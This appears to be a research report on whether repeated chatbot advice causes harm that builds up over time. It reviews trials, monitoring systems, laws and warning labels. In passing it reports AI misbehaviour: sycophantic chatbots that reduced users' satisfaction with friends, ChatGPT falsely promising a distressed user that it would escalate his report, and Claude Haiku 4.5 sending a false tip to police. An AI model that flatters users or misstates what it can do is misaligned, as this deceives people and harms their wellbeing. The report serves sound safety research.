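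The advice had little effect on how people felt. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but there was no difference at the follow-up. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better or worse than none.

The trial also shows how easily people could blame a chatbot for an illness they would have developed anyway. In every group, including the one that only talked about hobbies, 6% to 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. If a million people each asked a chatbot about a personal problem, some 60,000 to 80,000 would probably have clearly worse symptoms a few weeks later even if the advice had no effect.

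The control group was too small to rule out a moderate increase in the rate of deterioration among the advice seekers. If the nine groups were equal in size, it contained about 250 people, and the trial could have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. Each person had only one conversation, so the trial did not test whether effects accumulate over repeated conversations.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a joint trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to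 the season.

The finding that drew most attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so reverse causation is a serious possibility. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for someone who became lonelier and used the chatbot more after a relationship ended in the second week. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of about 28.

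The results from random assignment are firmer but mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who chose their own topics. Randomisation does not fully protect these comparisons from bias, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned voice and topic had affected.

Kirk and colleagues measured emotional and social health before and after four weeks of conversations with an AI model every weekday. Relationship-seeking versions of the model had no detectable effect on either measure compared with relationship-avoiding versions. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect over a month.

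People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people in the parallel trial who had only one conversation, they were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have got from other conversations, rather than being directly harmed. This is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

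A few people can be severely harmed even when the average effect is near zero. If one participant in 200 had deteriorated by two standard deviations and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations. The trials also exposed people to safer chatbots than the public uses. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful answers, which 22 of their participants would otherwise have seen. Akbulut and colleagues rewrote their model's instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. Such precautions are right, but they mean a null result applies only to chatbots with the same precautions.

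### Dependence and other relationships

The evidence for build-up is stronger for attachment than for wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their sadness ratings rose by about two points out of 100 per week across all versions of the model, and faster for the more relationship-seeking ones. Meanwhile, those versions became less appealing. In the first conversation, people found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points.

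One would expect this pattern if people were coming to want something more while enjoying it less, as happens in addiction. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a month-long routine.

Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether their sadness at parting from the model and their liking for it had risen or fallen. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated, given that sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%.

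The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. The figure was one in 11 when emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model were compared with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one. It is unknown whether these people would have gone on to neglect work or friends, and their measured health had not worsened by the end of the month.

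Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over three weeks, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

The change in whom people wanted to ask appeared early and then persisted, so it does not seem to grow with each conversation. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one sycophantic conversation made them expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. The fall in social satisfaction after three weeks was 0.20. The two measures differ, but these results give no evidence that three weeks of sycophantic conversations have much more effect than one.

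People felt increasingly understood over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but less understood over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues'. The trials used different models and questions and were run in different countries. Until someone repeats one of the trials with the other's model, neither trend is a safe basis for predicting the effects of a year of use.

### Evidence of benefit

There is also evidence that chatbots can help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is better evidence of benefit than any of the trials above provide, because the participants were ill and the comparison group had no chatbot. However, a waiting list is easy to beat, because people on it know they aren't being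 treated yet. The trial also tested a specialised product, while most people who seek support from chatbots use general-purpose ones.

General chatbots often give good advice by expert standards. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared AI answers to questions about wellbeing with the most popular answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The comparison with Reddit matters because many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have asked the internet, not a therapist. However, the studies did not follow anyone who acted on the answers.

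Newer models also respond better to people in distress. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 answers from different models in serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which produced most of the chats in Moore and colleagues' logs. On an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5.

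These are the company's own figures, and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. The improvement is still too large to dismiss, so evidence about GPT-4o may overstate the risk from later models. But it does not show that users are healthier, which would require following people who used the old and new models, as the trials of wellbeing followed their participants.

The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Loneliness fell slightly in Fang and colleagues' trial, but there was no comparison group for this result, and Kirk and colleagues found no improvement in social health. People felt more cheerful straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model than to a relationship-avoiding one, but the effect shrank over the month. A brief improvement in mood can still be worthwhile, especially for someone with nobody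 else to talk to that evening.

### Skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths on the video. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 184 of the later patients rather than 145.

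The outcome matters to patients, and the fall in detection is larger than chance would easily produce. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in which patients were examined could have contributed. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma, so the detection rate depends heavily on who is examined. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every reason a doctor might have left the software off for a particular patient once it was available.

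The doctors in the study used the software repeatedly, but the study does not show that heavier users lost more skill or that the loss grew from month to month. Either finding would make it more likely that the effect builds up with repeated use.

Trainees may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. The two findings could both be true, since the software may teach beginners what to look for while experts come to rely on it and stop looking for themselves.

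Colonoscopy software marks a spot on a screen, which is a very different task from advising someone about a marriage. For chatbots, the closest evidence is the four-week study described earlier, in which people's unaided judgement of misinformation declined. Nobody has yet shown a similar decline in how well people handle their own decisions or quarrels, the skill that personal advice would be most likely to weaken.

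### How strong the evidence is for each outcome

In the table, "moderate" means at least one large randomised trial supports the finding, and "weak" means only small, uncontrolled or indirect studies support it. None of the chatbot trials lasted longer than eight weeks, so the grades for build-up don't cover longer periods.

| Outcome | After one conversation | Build-up with repeated use |
|---|---|---|
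| Feeling in the right in a conflict | Moderate evidence of an increase, compared with a chatbot that does not flatter | Moderate evidence against a general rise in certainty over three weeks |
| Delusions | Little evidence either way | Weak evidence of harm, from self-selected cases; enough to justify investigation |
| General wellbeing | Moderate evidence of no lasting difference from casual chat | Moderate evidence against an average effect of relationship-seeking models over four weeks; rare severe harm remains possible |
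| Loneliness | Little evidence either way | Weak evidence of slight relief; weak evidence of harm from heavy use |
| Attachment to the chatbot | No effect on wanting AI companionship a month later | Moderate evidence of growth over four weeks; weak evidence that it becomes harmful dependence |
| Satisfaction with other people | Moderate evidence that sycophancy makes them seem harder work | Moderate evidence of a small drop within three weeks, but no sign that it keeps growing |
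| Skill | Weak evidence of a loss, which may be temporary | Weak evidence of a loss, mostly from outside personal advice |

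## Surveillance that could detect harm from repeated AI advice

The longest chatbot trial lasted eight weeks, so if repeated AI advice causes harm over a year or more, researchers will have to detect it among ordinary users. Several channels already collect information about how chatbots affect people, but most record discrete events, which slow harm may never produce.

### Incident databases

The 2025 bromide poisoning is Incident 1166 in the AI Incident Database. The entry links five reports, including an abridged version of *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The case was easy to catalogue because it involved a hospital stay, a rare diagnosis that a laboratory could confirm, and doctors who published it. At a third of the dose, the man might only have felt tired and irritable, and nobody would have had a reason to measure his bromide.

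Anyone can search such a catalogue, and its editors can add a case soon after a news story appears, but someone else must first connect the harm with the AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news stories contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or diffuse harms.

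The totals are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites counts from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use doubled over that period, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by 20%, incidents per use rose by 29%.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately, and define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. They begin with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then sort the answer into one of four categories:

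- **Escalating:** harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

If the evidence is too poor to support even a rough estimate, they leave the question unclassified.

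Their case study shows how poor the evidence can be. They tried to count the conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database contained two matching cases for 2024. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six entries described individuals and three described safety tests. The other three were composite entries, including one drawn from a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these probably account for most of the increase. A single company announcement can therefore affect such a count far more than any change in what happened to users.

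This method can also mislead analysts when harm is slow, because the harm arrives after the exposure. Suppose the number of people asking a chatbot for advice doubles every year, and some of them come to harm two years later. For the first two years, exposure rises while recorded harm stays flat, so analysts would class the problem as "mitigating", which Mengesha and colleagues take as a hint that safeguards are working. Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing each year's harm with usage two years earlier, but they first have to suspect a delay and guess its length.

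### What chatbot companies monitor

Chatbot companies have much better records than any public database, and they can scan a conversation within seconds. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a combination of automated tools, reports from people and review by trained staff. The findings depend on what the company chooses to look for.

In early 2025, when some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI has since added such searches, which produced its weekly percentages, but people still have to deal with what the software finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside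 the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that alerts meant to tell parents a teenager might be suicidal have also failed to reach them.

These are failures to handle emergencies, the cases the systems exist to catch. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that monitoring concentrates on suicide and self-harm because these harms are visible and expose companies to lawsuits. Over weeks or months, a chatbot might also make someone dependent on it, encourage them to avoid their problems or strengthen a distorted belief. A filter that checks replies one at a time would miss these harms. The argument correctly describes what the filters can detect, but it does not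 establish that the slower harms are common, and the trials so far have found little sign of most of them.

A harmful act can escape notice even when it has a date and a written record. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Investigators looking for a gradual change in a user would not have a single message like this to find.

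AI companies could detect more harm than they do. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month believing that he had to save the world. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The pattern was therefore detectable with existing software, although this does not prove that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning at the time.

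Following an account over time is feasible too. OpenAI told European regulators that an automated system tracks each account's history of policy violations and sends warnings to the user. A similar system could track gradual changes by using a cumulative sum, a method that factories have used since the 1950s to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. Suppose that software gives each week's advice a score *x* from 0 to 100 for how one-sided it was. The running total *S* is:

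*S* (this week) = the larger of 0 and *S* (last week) + *x* − 30

The running total for a user whose advice usually scores 20 stays at or near zero. If the advice scores 40 every week, the total rises by 10 points a week and reaches an alarm level of 100 after ten weeks. An alarm that sounded only when a single week scored 90 would never go off for this user. One bad week at 90 adds 60 points to the total, which disappear over the next six weeks if the scores return to 20.

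The numbers are invented, and a company would have to set the real ones by comparing harmed users with unharmed ones. A high total would measure only exposure, and the user might be perfectly well. A sensible first response would therefore be to make the chatbot's answers less one-sided or show the user a private notice, before any employee reads the conversations.

### Reports from users and clinicians

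Users can report a bad answer to the company, but this has worked poorly. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful answers through OpenAI's European web form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says the company sent one reply within two weeks, which did not identify the report it answered. The test was small, and OpenAI may have acted on reports without replying. But the answers concerned suicide and eating disorders, so they should have been among the easiest to recognise as urgent.

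Brooks tried to report his experience to ChatGPT itself. Adler found that the chatbot promised to escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which it could not do. A user could easily believe such a promise and not report the problem anywhere else.

Doctors can report a patient's use of AI only if the patient tells them about it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The man with bromism mentioned ChatGPT only as he recovered. His doctors recommend that clinicians consider AI when they ask where patients get health information. If a clinic asked every new patient about AI, it would also learn how much patients without chatbot-related problems use it, and could use them as a comparison group.

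Williams and colleagues want a way to report adverse events from chatbots, as doctors already do for drugs. At present the closest equivalent is probably the Human Line Project's website, but most of the reports it gathered did not say how long the person had used a chatbot. A better form would always ask for:

- the chatbot, the model version if known, and the months of use
- what the person mostly asked about, and how often
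- the person's health before they started
- whether they stopped, and whether they then improved
- permission for an independent investigator to obtain the chat log

The question about stopping would make each report a simple stopping test, and the chat log would document the exposure. But a reporting system depends on someone suspecting the chatbot, so it would probably miss a small increase in divorces. It might work well for delusions about a chatbot, because the subject of the delusion suggests the cause.

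### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive reporting rules. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the sections on high-risk systems. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duties to monitor products after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73) are in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. But these duties bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply, so the duties will have little practical effect before December 2027.

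| Law | Whom it binds | When | Does gradual harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if it ends in serious injury to an identifiable person |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | The same, including serious harm to mental health |
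| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | From 2027 | No |

Most personal advice from chatbots falls outside the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The more relevant duty is in Article 55, which requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the reporting template: 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to mental or physical health, with updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. These deadlines suit an event that begins on a known day.

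The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health (DLA Piper, 2025). The word "indirectly" could cover a psychosis that developed over months of conversation. However, DLA Piper, a law firm, points out that many of the terms are vague or undefined. In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance with definitions and examples, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it covers only high-risk systems, not the separate duty on general-purpose models.

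The definition works badly when a product slightly raises the rate of a common illness. With a 10% increase, as in the earlier example, the product causes only about one case in 11. A chatbot company could honestly conclude that it had no good reason to blame its product for any particular case, and report none of them.

Post-market monitoring is more promising, because a company has to collect and analyse data without waiting for an incident. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a similar measure. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data. A company could meet a loosely worded duty by counting complaints. The Commission still has to issue guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

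The Digital Services Act, an older law, may be Europe's best means of detecting slow harm. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, including serious effects on people's mental wellbeing, even if no one can point to an incident. When an AI system qualifies as such a platform or is built into one, examination of the system under the European Union's Digital Omnibus starts with the Act's risk assessments and audits. This helps only with chatbots large enough to qualify.

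American law is much narrower. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires companies to publish their reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. If a chatbot slightly worsened the health of a million people over three years, there would be no single incident to report. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, deals mainly with disclosures and crisis procedures.

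States can also use their existing powers to demand information from a company. Several subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, as Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports. A subpoena can uncover records that a company would not publish, but officials usually issue one only after they suspect harm.

Treating some chatbots as medical devices would add further safety duties. According to Williams and colleagues, Australia's medicines regulator considers that a general-purpose AI system may be a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. Its developer must then either prevent that use or show that it is safe. But this classification does not guarantee long-term monitoring. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after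 release.

### Following users through their health records

Researchers could set up active surveillance of chatbots by asking users for permission to link their chatbot use to their health records, then following them for years. The chatbot company would supply monthly data on each user, such as the number of conversations about personal problems, the share in which the chatbot simply agreed, and which model answered. Health records would show diagnoses from before and after the person joined the study.

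Suppose an illness has a background rate of 30 per 100,000 a year, which is close to published estimates for new psychotic disorders, and heavier use of AI advice raises that rate by 10%. Suppose also that half of the participants are heavier users. If *N* people fall ill and advice makes no difference, about *N*/2 of them will be heavier users, with a standard deviation of √*N*/2. If advice does raise the risk, the expected share of heavier users is 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, which is 0.0238*N* more people than *N*/2.

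To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of significance, the expected excess must be 2.8 standard deviations:

0.0238*N* = 2.8 × √*N*/2

This gives √*N* = 58.8, so the study needs about 3,450 cases. At 30 cases per 100,000 people a year, collecting them would take about 11.5 million person-years, or about 11 million if 30 is the rate among lighter users alone.

No one could recruit and supervise that many people for a trial. But OpenAI alone had 800 million weekly users in 2025, and several countries keep health registers for their whole population. If 2.3 million of the roughly 28 million people in the Nordic countries joined, about one in 12, five years of follow-up would provide the 11.5 million person-years.

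If only one participant in ten is a heavy user, the study needs 2.8 times as many cases, because the small group limits the precision of the comparison. If harm begins only after three years of heavy use, a five-year study of new users could detect it only in the last two years, and 5.75 million people would have to join. Large effects need far less data, and a doubled risk would show up with about 70 cases, or 150,000 person-years. A modest study could therefore rule out a large danger within a few years, even if it could not rule out a small one.

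Smaller studies can also investigate commoner outcomes. The table gives the size of each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Size of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Illness affecting 30 per 100,000 a year | 10% increase | 5.5 million person-years |
| Separation, at 2% a year | 10% increase | 81,000 person-years |
| Clear worsening of depression or anxiety, in 7% of people | 10% increase | 22,000 people |
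| The same | Rise from 7% to 10% | 1,350 people |
| Average score on a loneliness questionnaire | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 people |

A study of 50,000 people who answered questions about their mood, relationships and habits every three months could therefore detect most of these differences within about three years, if half the participants were heavier users and few dropped out. It would also cover outcomes that medical records omit, such as whether people have stopped confiding in friends. Williams and Scurrell regard drug surveillance as the closest model for tracking harms such as dependence and the loss of skills.

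### Privacy, control of the data and false alarms

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so many will object to any system that studies their conversations. They have reason to be wary, because contractors read real ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). Europe's highest court has ruled that the company collecting the data must tell users (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

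A health study could work without anyone reading participants' chats. The company's software would classify the chats, as Anthropic's did in its study of 1.5 million conversations, and release only monthly counts for each participant. An independent body would use a code to link those counts to health records and would keep names separate. The law would bar the company, insurers and police from using the linked data. Participants would have to opt in.

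Asking for consent creates its own bias, because people who become paranoid are especially likely to withdraw. The consent form should therefore ask whether researchers may keep the data collected before a participant withdraws. Researchers should also publish how many heavier and lighter users withdraw. If many more heavier users than lighter users do, the study may be missing the people researchers most need to follow.

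Companies also have a financial interest in the result. Williams and Scurrell argue that they are likely to put off work on slow harms, which surface late and are hard to attribute to a product. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. After its joint trial with MIT linked heavy use to loneliness, safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, according to a Khaleej Times article copied on the MIT Media Lab's website. The criticism was partly fair, but weak evidence was a reason to run a better study, and a break reminder would have been easy to add and remove.

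An outside group should choose the outcomes and publish the analysis plan before it sees any data. An auditor should check the AI company's counts against a sample of consenting users' logs. The company should also keep its old classifiers, so that a change in software is not mistaken for a change in users. In Europe, the Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms.

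One company's records are not enough to measure a person's exposure to AI advice, because a light user of ChatGPT may be a heavy user of Claude. Misclassifying such people as lightly exposed would hide part of any real effect, just as prescription records do when they count patients who never take the drug as exposed. Several companies would have to take part, or participants would have to report what other AI products they use.

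Confounding is the hardest objection to answer, because a small hidden difference between heavier and lighter users could explain a 10% increase. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who use a chatbot heavily for advice with people, matched on earlier health, who use it just as heavily for programming. They can ignore use in the months before a diagnosis, when the illness may already have begun. They can also look at a condition that advice is very unlikely to cause. If heavier users also have 10% more appendicitis, the groups probably differ in some other way, such as how readily they see a doctor.

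Companies could provide a better comparison by randomly choosing which users get a new model first. Researchers could then compare users with and without the new model without worrying that sicker people had chosen one of the models. The comparison would last only until everyone had the new model, so it would suit effects that appear within weeks or months.

A system that examines many outcomes will also raise false alarms. Suppose researchers test 200 outcomes, five of which are made worse by AI advice. If they have an 80% chance of detecting each real harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding an increase in each of the other outcomes, they can expect four true alarms and about five false ones. If they then repeat the tests that raised an alarm in a separate group of the same size, they can expect to confirm about three of the true alarms, with about a one in eight chance of confirming any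 false one. Publishing the first alarms as unconfirmed signals would let other researchers start checking them, without telling millions of people that their chatbot had made them ill.

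## Labels and warnings for harm that builds up

A warning costs less than a ban and needs less proof. US rules recommended one for bromide medicines before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended their sale as over-the-counter daytime sedatives. CustomsMobile's *Drugs; recommended warning and caution statements* reproduces the wording. It said that buyers should not give bromides to children or take them if they had kidney disease, and should stop taking them and see a doctor if a rash appeared or if "nervous symptoms persist, recur frequently, or are unusual".

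### The bromide caution

Some of this was good advice. The kidneys remove bromide, so people with kidney disease accumulate more of it, and a rash is easy to see. But many people bought bromide because they already had nervous symptoms. Someone who was still on edge after ten days could not tell whether her old complaint was continuing or the drug had begun to poison her. The caution correctly advised stopping in either case, but to follow it she had to notice that her nerves were worse than they should be while taking a drug that causes confusion and memory loss. Hodges's patient, who raised her own dose as she grew more nervous, might have taken her symptoms as a reason for another dose regardless of the warning on the bottle.

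The caution also had no time limit, although others on the same list did. Buyers of phenacetin, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys, were told not to take it regularly for more than 10 days without consulting a doctor, and the limit for cobalt was two months. Even a 10-day limit could have been too long for bromide, since an adult taking the maximum recommended dose could become intoxicated in about eight days.

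By the accumulation formula, someone who took bromide on five days in every 30 would never have more than 5.4 daily doses in their body, compared with 17.8 for someone who took it every day. But bromide does little until it has built up, so a limit short enough to be safe might have made the product useless, however the label was worded.

The FDA published the list on 29 March 1974, but the caution's wording may be older. According to Counsel Stack's *Interpretative Statements Re Warnings on Drugs and Devices for Over-the-Counter Sale*, the wording was an FDA recommendation, so the text on a particular bottle may have differed.

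Nobody seems to have measured whether the caution prevented any poisonings. That would have been hard to measure, because Bromo-Seltzer dropped bromide in 1975 and other makers followed within a few years, which would have reduced cases anyway. FindLaw still listed the caution in January 2025, 45 years after shops had to stop selling the sedatives.

### Four jobs for a label

A label can disclose an ingredient, limit the dose or duration, name an early sign of harm, or tell people where to report it. Each job depends on the user in a different way:

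| Job | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose an ingredient | The name "clioquinol" on every brand that contained it | The reader does not know what the ingredient does |
| Limit dose or duration | Phenacetin: 10 days of regular use, then consult a doctor | The user loses count, or the complaint outlasts the limit |
| Name an early sign | Quinine: stop if your ears ring | The sign resembles the original complaint |
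| Say where to report harm | A telephone number for suspected side effects | The user does not suspect the product |

Disclosing an ingredient can help investigators even when it doesn't help users. Japanese researchers dropped their suspicion of clioquinol partly because they mistook two brands of it for different drugs.

Someone who takes quinine for cramp has reason to suspect the tablets if her ears start ringing, because the symptom is new to her. A list of symptoms could not warn bromide users in the same way, because the harm resembled the complaint they were treating. For slow harms of this kind, a time limit is usually safer than a list of symptoms, because counting days requires less insight than judging one's own state of mind.

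### What warnings on cigarettes change

Researchers have studied tobacco warnings in far more detail than warnings on sedatives. In a trial that Noel Brewer and colleagues published in 2016, 2,149 American smokers had either picture warnings on the front and back of their packets or the usual text on the side. After four weeks, 40% of those with pictures had tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

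The pictures therefore produced about one extra attempt to quit for every 17 smokers, and one extra week without cigarettes for every 53. The second result is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Because the trial compared two kinds of warning, it cannot show how well either works compared with a packet with no warning.

In a smaller trial, David Strong and colleagues (2021) gave some of 357 smokers packets with picture warnings for three months. The pictures made cigarettes less appealing and led smokers to think more about quitting, but did not change how much they smoked. The trial was too small to contradict the earlier result, because it would have needed nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3.8% and 5.7%.

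Cigarettes are a favourable case for warnings. The harm is severe and well established, the message is the same for every smoker, and the warning is in the smoker's hand each time they take out a cigarette. If an extra 1.9% of smokers quit for good, that would still be worthwhile, because it would be 190,000 people in a country with ten million smokers. But a warning about AI advice would have much weaker evidence behind it, and there is little reason to expect it to change behaviour more.

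### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to attach warnings to some medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 common patient questions three times. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

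The yearly averages are rough. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 figure combines Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, with others such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2.5%. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The researchers tested the models through APIs, so app users may have seen different results. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on their successors.

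Fewer disclaimers do not necessarily mean worse advice. Sharma and colleagues did not count a recommendation to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer that told someone to go straight to hospital could be recorded as having none. Even in 2022, disclaimers were rare where a slow poison would be the main concern. They appeared in only 0.3% of answers about the safety of medicines, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health.

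Bringing back the old disclaimer would do little about harm that builds up, because the disclaimer is the same in the first answer as in the hundredth. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers that adapt to how serious the question is. For repeated advice, disclaimers would also have to adapt to how often the user had asked for it.

### Laws that require reminders

American states have mostly chosen a different message, that the chatbot is not human. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require this disclosure (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws usually define a companion chatbot as one that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations, which may include some general-purpose chatbots.

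| Law | Who gets reminders | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, since November 2025 | All users | Notice that they are not talking to a human, when they start and every three hours of continuing use |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Notice that the chatbot is not human and a reminder to take a break, every three hours of continuing use |
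| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Children | Usage reminders, periodic notices that they are talking to an AI, and default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |

Under New York Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. It also requires companies to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

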